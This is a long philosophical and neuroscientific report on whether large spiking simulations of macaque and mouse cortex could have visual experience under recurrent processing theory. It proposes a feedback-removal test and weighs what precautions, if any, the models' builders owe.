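The jump is the ignition that global neuronal workspace theory takes to be the moment a stimulus becomes conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, if the monkey sees the stimulus on some trials and not on others, the late interaction between V1 and higher visual areas should differ too. In the model, V1's average activity was almost the same on both kinds of trial. A supporter of Lamme could reply that the animal sees the stimulus on both, and that ignition only makes it available for report. The simulation is compatible with that reply but doesn't support it.

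Klatzmann and colleagues' model is not strong evidence for the workspace theory either, because they built in the features that favour it. They counted a trial as a detection when one prefrontal area stayed active. They also tried many combinations of receptors and target cells. Some kept the whole cortex active, including V1, and others let all activity die away. They chose one that kept only the higher areas active, because it fitted the recordings best. The receptor measurements are more independent, but they are evidence about how ignition works, not about whether it is conscious. Klatzmann and colleagues accept this, and say that their mechanism could still explain the activity if the workspace theory is wrong.

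Recordings of late activity in V1 have given mixed results. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme found less of it when monkeys missed a textured figure, whereas experiments with faint stimuli have often found little sustained activity in early areas. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that many tasks do not require the fine detail V1 represents. If so, their detection task was poorly suited to revealing Lamme's late signal, and we would expect a model of that task to lack it.

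The model also leaves out cortical layers, different types of inhibitory neuron, the thalamus and the time spikes take to travel between areas. Its V1 has no spatial layout, so it could not represent a figure. But activity does return to the early areas, where its net effect seems to be inhibitory. Lamme's theory does not require returning signals to increase firing, so it would be worth cutting the feedback connections to see how V1's activity changes.

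### A removal test for the clustered macaque model

The clustered macaque model is the best candidate for a first removal test, because a pulse to V1 already reaches the higher areas and the model includes the connections back from them. The test would need only small changes to the simulations Pronold and colleagues have published.

1. Run the intact model without a pulse for 20 simulated seconds. For each group of V1 neurons, record how many spikes arrive from other areas, and through synapses of what strength.
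2. Choose four V1 clusters. On each trial, send one of them random spikes at 30 per second for 50 milliseconds, through the connections that carry background input. Give each cluster 50 pulses, one second apart, for 200 trials in all.
3. Delete every connection into V1 from the other 31 areas, but keep V1's own connections to them. Replace the lost input with random spikes at the resting rates from step 1, through synapses of the same strengths. Then repeat the 200 trials.
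4. In both runs, measure the firing of excitatory neurons in the stimulated cluster during the first 20 milliseconds and again from 80 to 200 milliseconds. Subtract the rate just before the pulse.

The early window has to be short because V2 is so close to V1 that its feedback could arrive soon after. The late window opens 30 milliseconds after the pulse ends, so any V1 activity then must come from V1's own loops or from other areas. Deleting only the connections into V1 leaves the upward path intact, whereas Joglekar and colleagues removed feedback everywhere.

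The replacement input needs the most care. If a V1 neuron has 500 synapses from other areas whose neurons fire 3 times a second at rest, it should get 1,500 random spikes a second in their place. This matches the average rate of real feedback but not its slow rise and fall as clusters take turns being active. If V1's resting activity changes after the swap, the modellers should replay the spikes recorded in step 1 instead, starting each trial at a random point. The replayed spikes keep the natural fluctuations but cannot respond to the pulse.

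Whether 200 trials are enough depends on how much the late response varies. If its standard deviation from trial to trial were 5 spikes per second, the standard error of the difference between the two runs would be

$$5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{200}} = 0.5$$

so a drop of 2 spikes per second would stand out clearly. A pilot with 20 trials would give the real figure. The two runs add up to 400 simulated seconds, or about 27 hours of computing, plus 14 hours to build the network twice.

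A reasonable standard for passing, fixed in advance, is that the early response differs by less than 5% between the runs and the late response falls by at least a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall that excludes zero. The threshold of a fifth is a judgement. The standard also leaves open whether feedback creates the late response or only strengthens it, a question that *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode* raises about the figure signal. If the late response disappeared, that would favour the view that feedback creates it.

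The late response might also stay the same, in which case V1's own loops sustain it and the model fails. There may also be no late response in either run, perhaps because the model's synapses act too briefly. The obvious addition would then be slower receptors like those in Klatzmann's model. If the late response grew without feedback, the higher areas would be suppressing V1 on balance, and the modellers should check whether they can still tell from V1's late spikes which of the four clusters received the pulse. In the mouse experiments, silencing LM reduced this kind of information without lowering average firing.

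The result can be compared with an experiment in monkeys. *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation* reports that researchers silenced the endings of V4's feedback fibres inside V1 while leaving V1's local and feedforward inputs intact. Single V1 neurons responded less strongly, and the population encoded the stimulus less accurately, mainly in the upper layers. The simulated V1 also has layers, so the modellers could cut only its connections from V4 and check whether layer 2/3 is again affected most. The model cannot perform the monkeys' attention task, so only the pattern across layers could be compared fairly.

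The same set-up could test masking by adding a second pulse to a different V1 cluster 40 milliseconds after the first. V1 clusters already suppress one another slightly, so researchers would have to run the test with and without feedback to show that the mask had interrupted the loop.

Testing figures on backgrounds requires a different model, most likely the Allen Institute's V1 joined to LM. The steps would be the same, with the squares from the monkey experiments in place of the pulse. It would be worth using more than one kind of figure, because a model could succeed with one and fail with another. *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes* found that monkey V1 uses one mechanism to separate whole figures from their background and another for local differences in features.

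## Whether such dynamics in a simulation would be a sign of experience

Suppose a team ran the missing simulations and one of the models passed all five tests. To conclude that this model has visual experience, we would need four premises:

1. Recurrent processing theory is true.
2. What the theory requires is a pattern of processing, whatever carries it out.
3. A computer simulation can have that pattern, and not merely describe it.
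4. This model has it.

The argument is valid, but the doubts about its premises multiply. With invented probabilities of 30%, 80%, 50% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier premises hold, the chance that all four are true is

$$0.3 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.012$$

or about 1%. A false premise would not show that the model lacks experience, because a different theory might attribute experience to it on other grounds.

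### Is the theory true?

At a conference in 2022, proponents of four theories of consciousness debated what their theories explain and what would refute them. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025) describe the debate, add a fifth theory, and find much more disagreement than agreement, even about which states are conscious. When people fail to notice an object because they are attending to something else, Lamme's theory implies they consciously saw it, while workspace and higher-order theories imply they did not.

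The rival theories would also judge the cortical models differently.

| Theory | What it requires | What it would probably say of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace theory | Ignition that makes information available across the brain | Klatzmann's model ignites, but has few specialised processes to share information with |
| Higher-order theories | A representation of the system's own perceptual states | Not conscious, because nothing in them monitors their perception |
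| Integrated information theory | Physical parts that affect one another as an irreducible whole | The answer depends on the computer, not on the simulated neurons |
| Predictive processing | Predictions about the causes of sensory input, corrected by errors | No clear verdict, since it does not yet say what suffices for experience |

Lamme's case rests largely on the unity of what we see. The brain has 30 to 40 visual areas that handle different kinds of information, yet we see one scene. Faces that people cannot see still activate a face-selective area, and people see a face only when that area interacts with lower ones. Lamme argues that loops between visual areas, not frontal activity, explain this unity.

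An experiment in which monkeys looked for a dot so faint that they often missed it suggests the opposite. According to Stanislas Dehaene, who argued for the workspace theory, V1 and V4 responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, but activity in prefrontal neurons jumped to a high level only when they did. It also jumped when they reported a dot that wasn't there. Lamme can reply that the monkeys saw some of the dots they didn't report. That is possible, but then his theory predicts little about what an animal will do.

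*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* points out that if we set reports aside, the only sign of an unreported experience is the recurrence itself, so we cannot independently check whether recurrence is sufficient for experience. The problem is worse for simulations, because inferring experience from their dynamics requires recurrence to be sufficient, and they usually produce no reports.

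The evidence also comes mostly from subjects whom everyone already takes to be conscious. Mudrik and colleagues draw on a database of 503 experiments, in which 97% of the work on Lamme's theory concerns what a subject is conscious of rather than whether the subject is conscious at all. With a simulation, we must first ask whether it is conscious at all. Recurrence could determine which stimuli an awake brain experiences without being enough to create experience in a system that has none.

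### A pattern, or a kind of wiring?

Some statements of the theory seem to make the second premise true by definition. *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states the theory without mentioning living cells: a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones.

Lamme's theory is listed as a form of functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does, not what it is made of, in a table that Mudrik and colleagues asked each proponent to help prepare. The relevant functions include grouping features and separating figures from backgrounds, and they "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". This supports the second premise, but it also suggests that a system could perform the same functions without recurrence and still be conscious. Yet Lamme said in the debate that experience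 without recurrence would be a big challenge to the theory. These positions are hard to reconcile unless only recurrence can perform those functions.

Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, argue that no function requires recurrence, because a feedforward network can approximate whatever a recurrent network does with its inputs. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other for three time steps. We can replace them with three pairs (A1 and B1, A2 and B2, A3 and B3), each sending signals only to the next. The last pair ends up in the same state as the original neurons. To unfold 400 milliseconds of the clustered macaque model in this way, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, we would need 4,000 copies of its 4.13 million neurons, or about 16.5 billion neurons.

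Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment could support a theory on which one of these networks is conscious and the other is not, because they would behave and report identically. But *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that they match only if we leave both networks alone. If we disable A at the second step, it is still disabled at the third, whereas disabling A2 leaves A3 working. Anyone who can disable parts of a network can therefore tell whether it has loops. Removal tests disable parts in this way, which is easy to do in a simulation.

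This reply shows that recurrence is a real, measurable property, but not that it matters for experience. Doerig and colleagues are right that behaviour alone could never settle whether it does.

### Two neurons and the missing ingredient

If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, even a very small recurrent network should be conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, point out that two neurons connected in both directions form a recurrent system. Few people would call such a pair conscious, so recurrent processing theory seems incomplete.

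Adding neurons does not help. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think this network more capable of consciousness than a line of three. Nor does it help to require complexity. They describe a network of nine neurons, in three weakly linked groups of three, that scores highly on one proposed measure. The neurons in each group settle the first bit of their shared state by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, and so on. Agreeing on $p$ bits takes

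$$200\,(1 - 2^{-p})$$

milliseconds, which is always less than 200. The group can therefore have as rich a set of states as we like without needing more neurons or time.

One could accept that tiny networks are conscious, but then large ones contain too many subjects. In Joglekar and colleagues' spiking network, each area has 2,000 neurons and any two connect in a given direction with a probability of 10%. Each area should therefore have about

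$$\frac{2000 \times 1999}{2} \times 0.1^2 \approx 20{,}000$$

pairs that connect in both directions, and the 29 areas should have about 580,000. If each pair is conscious, we need a rule that says whether the network has one experience or more than half a million. The same problem arises for the brain, which Doerig and colleagues say might contain billions of conscious subsystems.

Lamme accepts that there is a problem, and in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) asks whether we should accept that consciousness is extremely widespread or look for "missing ingredients" that would set a lower limit. A forum post, *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, quotes Lamme as writing that the distinction between feedforward and recurrent processing "already exists between two reciprocally connected neurons". In the 2022 debate, Lamme added that some recurrence survives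 in deeply unconscious states and also occurs in the spinal cord, so the theory needs a more exact account of what kind of recurrence it requires, and how much.

Lamme has suggested several possible ingredients. One is the extent of the interaction. *Is it all about distance, or time?* proposes that a sharp transition to conscious processing may occur when recurrence lasts long enough or spreads far enough. Another is the loops' role in combining features into an organised percept. Lamme also mentions perceptual learning and NMDA receptors as possibilities.

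None of these requirements excludes small networks by itself. Two neurons can keep each other active for several seconds, and the synapses between them can learn. Perceptual organisation needs a larger network, because it involves representing several features in several places, but a network with one unit for each of two orientations at each of nine places has only 18 units. A supporter of the theory could say that such a network has a very faint experience, or could add more requirements.

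The kind of loop may matter too. *Open and closed loops* describes a computational model of attention that relies heavily on feedback to strengthen relevant signals. Its builders also link consciousness to closed loops, but they say the model does not explain consciousness and that not every kind of feedback is essential to it.

A detailed model of cortex might include something needed for experience that a simple recurrent network lacks, because its builders copy many features of the brain without having to know which ones matter. But the models in this report tend to leave out the ingredients that Lamme has suggested: most have fixed synapses, many lack NMDA receptors, and none has been shown to organise a scene through its recurrent loops.

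### How large a loop?

The Allen Institute's V1 model has millions of connections among its own neurons, and it can hold an image in memory without a higher area. This raises the question of whether loops inside one area could be enough for experience.

Lamme's early papers support both answers to this question, as does Lamme's account in the 2022 debate. *The function of conscious vision* suggests that perceptual operations become more conscious the longer they take and the farther their signals travel. On that view, loops within V1 would contribute little to consciousness.

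However, distance is an awkward measure for a simulation, because the program represents 20 millimetres between two neurons only as a delay in the signals they exchange. If the second premise is right, physical distance can matter only through its effects, such as delay or the variety of information that the loop brings together.

The functional reading also makes it hard to give the border between two areas special importance. If a single simulated area could separate figures from backgrounds as well as a whole visual system does, a functionalist would have no obvious reason to treat the two differently.

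The theory originally required feedback to return all the way to V1, but Lamme no longer thinks this is necessary. A loop between V4 and the temporal cortex might be enough, so a model in which no feedback reached V1 would not automatically be ruled out. It is still unclear how many neurons and areas must take part. Mudrik and colleagues ask whether feedback from V2 to V1 is enough or whether the loop has to include the whole visual system.

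### Does a simulation have the pattern?

A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. The third premise is true if experience is more like addition.

A running simulation does more than describe a loop, because its events cause one another. When a simulated V1 neuron crosses its threshold, the program schedules a spike for the V2 neurons it connects to. That spike changes numbers in the computer's memory, which can make a V2 neuron fire and later change the number that stands for the V1 neuron's voltage. If we remove the first spike, the later ones may not occur. A video of the same run would show the same spikes in the same order, but erasing one would not affect the others. In the Allen Institute's V1 model with recorded feedback, only the local loops operate. LM's spikes come from a recording, so activity in V1 cannot change them.

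Functionalists think that reproducing these dynamics is enough for experience. Dehaene says the architecture behind conscious processing could in principle run on a machine, and gives the example of a phone whose apps could flexibly share information to reach a goal. Functionalists also use a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to say at which replacement experience would disappear. The argument is persuasive if such chips are possible, but some critics deny that anything except a living neuron could do everything a neuron does.

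*Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* raises a more practical doubt: it is hard to imagine how today's digital computers could implement, or even simulate, recurrence as intricate as the brain's. The simulation of the whole mouse cortex largely answers the doubt about simulation, since it has 26 billion synapses and loops throughout. But the number of synapses does not settle whether the computer also *implements* that recurrence.

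According to integrated information theory, such dynamics in a simulation would not be a sign of experience. The theory identifies an experience with the way a system's physical parts constrain one another's past and future states. In a computer, this depends on the layout of the processors and memory, which stays the same whether the computer is simulating V1 or calculating wages. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues conclude in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that digital computers might in principle emulate every function of a conscious human "without experiencing anything", or at least anything like what we experience.

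Christof Koch, a co-author of the Allen Institute's 2020 V1 model, agrees. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), he and Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, write that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it faithfully simulated the human brain. So at least one of the V1 model's builders has a principled reason to think that it feels nothing and that making it more accurate would not change this.

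If integrated information theory is correct, Lamme's theory is false, so one could treat this as an objection to the first premise. But a supporter of Lamme could also adopt the physical criterion and require the feedback to run through physical connections. A chip with a physical circuit for each neuron and connection might then qualify, even though an ordinary computer would not.

The theory's implications make it hard to rely on. According to Doerig and colleagues, its proponents accept that two neurons connected in both directions are conscious. Combined with Koch and Tononi's view, this implies that two such cells in a dish would be conscious, while a complete simulation of a human brain would have little or no consciousness. The theory's measure of consciousness also can't be calculated exactly for anything as large as a brain, so experimenters have had to test the theory indirectly.

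### Living brains and simulated ones

Another objection comes from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who suggests that perhaps only living systems can be conscious, a view known as biological naturalism. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, primarily to regulate the body and stay alive. Perceiving the outside world is an extension of the same process. The cortical models have no body to regulate, and their neurons use no energy and cannot die.

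In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth questions whether we can separate what a brain does from what it is made of, as we separate software from hardware. A program can move unchanged from one computer to another, but a neuron's signalling is bound up with its chemistry and its need to keep itself alive. If experience depends on processes of this kind, simulating a brain would no more create experience than simulating digestion would digest food. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but becomes more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. The cortical models are much more like brains than most AI systems are, but hardly any more like living things.

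One reply is that defenders of the view need to specify which feature of life matters. If it is something a system does, such as maintaining itself or predicting its own needs, modellers could try to build it in. The objection would then apply to present models, not to simulation in general. If the feature is the living material itself, we need a reason to think that the material makes the difference.

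Experiments that hide a stimulus can identify what differs between conscious and unconscious vision, but they provide little evidence about conditions that all the subjects share. Every subject was alive, so the results cannot show that life is unnecessary for conscious vision. Someone might object that life can't be the difference, since a monkey is just as alive when it misses a figure as when it detects one. That does show that being alive is not enough to see a particular figure, but life could still be necessary.

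Seth calls the connection between life and consciousness "as yet untestable". The functionalist alternative is also as yet untestable, which is why it is so hard to assign a probability to the third premise.

### Two indicators for a model

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) derived a list of "indicator properties" from several theories of consciousness for assessing AI systems. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. This means accepting the second and third premises, so their list is most useful for assessing the fourth. A 2025 article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, develops the same approach.

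Two of the indicators come from recurrent processing theory. The first is that the parts of a system that handle sensory input use algorithmic recurrence, meaning roughly that they repeatedly apply the same operations to the earlier results of those operations. The second is that these parts produce organised, integrated perceptual representations.

Most of the cortical models that receive a stimulus plausibly meet the first indicator. In the clustered macaque model, Joglekar and colleagues' networks, the Blue Brain Project's two touch areas and Ciceri and colleagues' three areas, later areas repeatedly send their results back to earlier ones. The Allen Institute's V1 model meets the indicator through its local connections, even without LM. The runs of the whole mouse cortex and the 2018 macaque model at rest are doubtful cases, because they had plenty of recurrence but no sensory input to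 process.

This indicator is too easy to meet to be much evidence of experience. On a loose reading, even a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron would meet it, because the neuron repeatedly updates its own earlier voltage. The indicator also doesn't specify how far the signals travel or what they carry, so the small-network problem applies to it too.

The second indicator is harder to meet because the activity has to represent how the parts of a scene belong together. The macaque models cannot do this because they have no map of the visual field, and the late activity in the Blue Brain model did not distinguish even four simple stimuli. The Allen Institute's trained V1 network can recognise handwritten digits, which is a better start. But its correct answers do not show that it has an organised representation of the image, because a network can recognise a seven without representing which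 strokes belong to the digit and which are stray marks.

An experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues, which Lamme cites, suggests a better test. It used Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs seem to mark the corners of a shape that isn't there. Rotating the discs makes the illusory shape disappear. The researchers could tell from activity in the visual cortex whether the discs had high or low contrast, even when a mask followed them. The mask disrupted the signal that distinguished the illusory shape from its absence, but distracting people's attention did not.

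Researchers could show the same figures to the Allen Institute's model of V1 joined to LM. They would train one decoder to read the contrast of the discs from the model's activity and another to read whether the discs form a shape, then add a mask. If the mask mainly impaired the shape decoder, the result would resemble the human results, and a general loss of activity could not explain it. Illusory gratings would be a fairer first choice, because they are known to evoke delayed responses in real mouse V1.

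A system could also meet the second indicator without the first. Feedforward networks can learn to mark which parts of a photograph belong to which object, and some do it very well. Such a network may be a better candidate for experience than any of the cortical models if Lamme's theory is about this function, but it is not a candidate if the theory is about recurrent loops.

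## What caution the builders might owe

On present evidence, it is unlikely that any of the cortical models has experiences. But people often take precautions against unlikely harms, and several philosophers have proposed rules for cases like this. Two models make good test cases for these rules. In the clustered macaque model, a signal from V1 reaches all the connected areas. The mouse cortex model on Fugaku has only run at rest, but it includes much more of an animal's brain.

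### What the model copies

Anders Sandberg, a bioethicist then at Oxford, accepts in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that the moral status of an emulated animal is uncertain, and proposes to judge its treatment by analogy with the real animal. He argues that we should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). One of his examples, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is a pinch to a simulated tail, for which the experimenter could supply virtual painkillers.

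The analogy needs an original brain, and it is hard to say what that would be for the cortical models. Sandberg uses "emulation" to mean software built from a detailed scan of a particular brain, so faithful that its causal structure is "essentially the same", according to Cision's *Can software suffer?*. The macaque model combines data from three species and leaves out most of the neurons, and the mouse model's individual connections are partly random.

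The nearest biological equivalent of the macaque model would be 32 small patches of cortex, wired together and kept alive without eyes, a thalamus or a body. Few people would protect such a preparation as much as they protect a monkey. The nearest equivalent of the mouse model would be an entire cortex cut off from the rest of the brain, which is more troubling because it includes much more of the animal.

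Sandberg is concerned less with the number of neurons in a model than with how they are organized. In a blog post on aleph.se, he compares Spaun, a model with 2.5 million neurons that can perform simple tasks, with Cotterill's CyberChild, which had only 21 neurons in each region. CyberChild worried him because its many regions formed a fairly complex network, making it in a sense more like an organism. By that standard, the mouse model's 86 regions matter more than its 9 million neurons.

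How faithful a copy has to be is an open question. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose legal and ethical standards for fidelity, with a minimum set of tests covering both the activity of the simulated neurons and what the emulated individual can do. The macaque model's neural activity has had some testing, but neither it nor the mouse model produces any behavior to test.

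### What the builders know and intend

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues from the principle that we should never risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines might outnumber people, so a mistake could be enormous and irreversible. Since we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, we cannot calculate the risk. He proposes using the time to reduce this ignorance, and lifting the ban early or extending it depending on what researchers learn.

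Neither cortical model was an attempt to create consciousness, so the ban would apply only if the builders knowingly risked it. Whether it applies therefore depends on what they believe, and the same program could be forbidden in one laboratory but allowed in another. A builder who agrees with Christof Koch that a digital computer would experience next to nothing can run any of these simulations in good conscience. But one who finds Lamme's theory plausible would be taking a known risk by continuing to run a model that had passed the five tests.

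The removal test would reduce our ignorance, as Metzinger wants, but if the model passed, anyone who takes the theory seriously would see later runs of it as riskier. Metzinger warns more generally that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first produces it.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, reject the ban for a related reason. They think research could show how to build useful systems that are not conscious, and that stopping the research would not prevent someone from creating a conscious system by accident. For example, an AI design called the Perceiver has some elements of a global workspace that nobody intended to put there.

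They would allow an organisation to develop conscious systems only if doing so would contribute significantly to preventing mistreatment or to understanding the risks and benefits, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. An organisation that believes it has created a conscious system by accident should generally pause. They wrote with AI laboratories in mind, but their principles also fit the cortical models well. A removal test on the macaque model is the kind of assessment they would want early on.

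### What the builders plan next

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk. *The edge of sentience in AI*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post on Birch's work, explains two of his categories. A sentience candidate is a system that we have reason to think may be sentient. An investigation priority has weaker evidence behind it but deserves further study. Birch puts the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in the second category. Artificial sentience came to seem a real issue to him after someone loaded a simulation of this worm into a Lego robot, which then behaved like a worm.

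Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. An organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has, or connects to, a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Birch means the rule to be acceptable to researchers who disagree about the neural basis of sentience.

Neither cortical model has a brainstem. Random background spikes keep the macaque model's neurons active, somewhat as a brainstem would, but they arrive at a constant average rate and don't regulate anything. If we extend the rule for organoids to simulations, neither model is a sentience candidate. But a worm is an investigation priority, so both models could be too.

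Birch also argues, in a 2024 book, that regulation should anticipate where present technology could credibly lead. The two models differ in this respect, because the Fugaku team hopes to build whole-brain models, which would have a brainstem, while the published successor to the Jülich group's model is another model of cortex.

Butlin and Lappas's recommendations also apply to these plans. They want organisations to understand the systems they have before building more advanced ones, and to take outside advice on whether to proceed. It would be hard to reconcile this with moving from the mouse cortex to a whole macaque brain before anyone had compared the mouse model with recordings.

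| Rule | Clustered macaque model | Whole mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's analogy | Weak, because it has only patches of vision-related areas | Stronger, because it has a whole cortex, though an isolated one |
| Metzinger's ban | Probably allowed, unless it passes the tests and its builders take Lamme's theory seriously | Probably allowed, though a whole-brain successor might not be |
| Birch's proportionate precautions | Investigate | Investigate, and plan now for a version with a brainstem |
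| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Run the removal test and publish the result | Validate it and seek outside advice before building a larger model |

The mouse model generally calls for more caution, even though nobody has yet run it with a stimulus. Someone who accepts Lamme's theory should instead be more cautious about the macaque model, because it is closer to having the dynamics the theory requires.

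### Could a model of vision suffer?

Recurrent processing theory is about perception, and an experience of a grey square need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Metzinger gives four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
- Some of the states in that self-model have negative value, such as a frustrated preference.
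- It cannot experience those states as mere representations, and so cannot distance itself from them.

The macaque model does not meet Metzinger's second condition for suffering, because it has no representation of itself. It also has no preferences to frustrate. So even if it had visual experience, it could not suffer on his account. The proposed ban is broader than this account requires, since it covers every kind of artificial consciousness. Metzinger could defend that breadth by pointing out that the four conditions are only a first working concept and may be wrong.

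The mouse model is a harder case because it includes part of the pain system. It simulates the whole cortex, including the anterior cingulate and insular areas, which contribute to the unpleasantness of pain in living mammals. It lacks the spinal cord and brainstem, which would bring signals of injury, and the amygdala, which is important for fear. With only background input, activity in its cingulate cortex probably doesn't represent anything bad.

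Butlin and Lappas distinguish consciousness from sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They report that many philosophers regard sentience as enough for moral status, and that the view that consciousness alone is enough is more controversial, although David Chalmers has defended it.

The usual example in favour of that claim is a being that thinks and perceives but has no emotions, which SelfAwarePatterns' *The semantic indeterminacy of sentience* (2024) calls a "philosophical Vulcan". It would seem wrong to kill a Vulcan who was halfway through proving a theorem just because it was in the way. If so, a conscious being can matter without being able to suffer.

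But the Vulcan also has a goal, and that may be what makes killing it seem wrong. A simulated visual cortex would have no goals. Metzinger describes a self-conscious being without preferences as remaining in "choiceless awareness", indifferent even to whether it continues to exist. It is hard to see how we could treat such a being well or badly. Showing the simulated cortex different pictures would change what it saw, but not make things better or worse from its point of view.

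This second argument seems stronger for the purely visual models, but it isn't conclusive. Sandberg is unsure whether a system needs experience to have moral status, since some environmental ethicists attribute that status to species and natural environments.

If bare experience did matter, one might worry about switching a model off. Death is bad partly because it permanently ends someone's experience, but Sandberg points out that an emulation can be stopped, copied and restored from a backup. The builders of a cortical model can usually repeat a run spike for spike with the same random seed. Keeping the files would therefore be an easy precaution, though it is unclear whether repeating an experience would benefit anyone.

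### Simulated disease and seizures

Disease research changes the moral question, because the researcher deliberately puts the model into a state that would be bad for an animal. The Fugaku team has proposed such research on seizures and Alzheimer's disease. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) observes that researchers already use large brain simulations to study disorders, "often seemingly without accompanying ethical reflection". Bradley and Saad cite a supercomputer simulation of Parkinson's disease by Jung and colleagues, who remark in passing that virtual interventions have none of the limitations of experiments on people.

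That freedom is one of the main attractions of a simulation. But a simulated disease is most useful when it closely resembles the real one, and a closer resemblance gives us more reason to think the model shares whatever the animal feels. Organoid researchers face a similar dilemma. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, notes that learning to distinguish conscious organoids from unconscious ones might mean creating some that suffer, but that without this knowledge researchers might cause suffering without realizing it.

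A person normally loses awareness during a seizure that involves the whole cortex, but can be awake and terrified during one confined to a small region. If the model's experiences followed the same pattern, the early part of a spreading seizure would matter more than the final stage, when the whole cortex is involved. An experimenter studying only the final stage could start the simulation there and avoid running the early part.

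Runaway activity also happens by accident, as it did in the 2018 macaque model and in Joglekar and colleagues' network. Any rule for simulated seizures should therefore cover the runs builders use to tune a model as well as planned experiments.

In Bradley and Saad's central thought experiment, a company creates Emma, an emulated human brain, by trial and error. During this tuning, she spends the equivalent of about a million years in a confused state resembling dreaming or psychosis before her thoughts become coherent. The company has already emulated a mouse and a rhesus monkey, which Bradley and Saad compare in a footnote with the Allen Institute's V1 model and the 2018 macaque model. The real models are far simpler than Emma and run for seconds or minutes, but their builders tune them in much the same way, by running them in states that no healthy brain would be in.

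Simulating Alzheimer's disease looks less worrying in the present model. Patients are often distressed because they notice themselves losing memory and abilities, but the model's synapses are fixed, so it cannot form new memories or notice that old ones have gone. There would be more reason to worry if the builders added plasticity.

### What builders do now

Published discussion of the welfare of brain models comes mainly from philosophers. Anton Arkhipov of the Fugaku project is one of five people who signed the preface to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which says that the report is mainly technical and does not examine ethics or consciousness. But the report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), mentions that ethical constraints around animal and human welfare become more complex and relevant at the scale of mouse and human brains. The announcements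 of the Fugaku model don't suggest that it might be conscious.

The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about €1 billion to spend over a decade, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) website. Its arrangements were more formal and included an ethics and society programme. The programme's formal opinions dealt with subjects such as data protection and the military use of brain research, where the people at risk are patients and the public.

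Researchers who work with living animals face much stricter rules. As *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains, every experiment on a living vertebrate in the United Kingdom needs a project licence, and the application must weigh the expected benefits against the harms. The researchers and their institution also need licences, and each institution has a review body for animal welfare. Scientists must also follow the "three Rs" by replacing animals where possible, reducing the number they use and refining procedures to cause less pain.

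In Britain, the mouse recordings behind Rimehaug and colleagues' model of V1 would have needed all of these approvals, but running the model would need none, because the rules cover only living animals. This difference is reasonable at present, because we have excellent evidence that mice feel pain and almost none that the models feel anything.

Organoid research is somewhere in between, and its oversight is developing faster. Researchers met in California in November 2025 to discuss it, and the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) has a section on why existing oversight is inadequate. Brain simulation would be easier to organise because the field is small. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and a norm adopted by a few laboratories would cover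 the largest models.

Good intentions may not be enough, however. Sandberg suspects that laboratories find it convenient to regard a simulation as morally unimportant, because the alternative means more work and awkward planning meetings. Once they have done so, they also have a motive not to reconsider. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulated minds depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics.

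Metzinger has little faith in political institutions either. While he served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, the group removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents. He blames this mainly on industry lobbyists, and concludes that scientists will first have to find a workable solution themselves.

### The case against precaution

The simplest objection is that the expected harm is tiny. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mouse model has experiences and, if it does, a 5% chance that a simulated seizure feels bad. Both figures are invented. For an experiment of 200 simulated seconds, the expected amount of suffering is

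$$0.01 \times 0.05 \times 200 = 0.1 \text{ seconds}$$

A real mouse might be in pain for hours after surgery for a similar experiment. Bradley and Saad think a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of having interests of its own, but one could reasonably call a 1-in-2,000 chance of suffering negligible.

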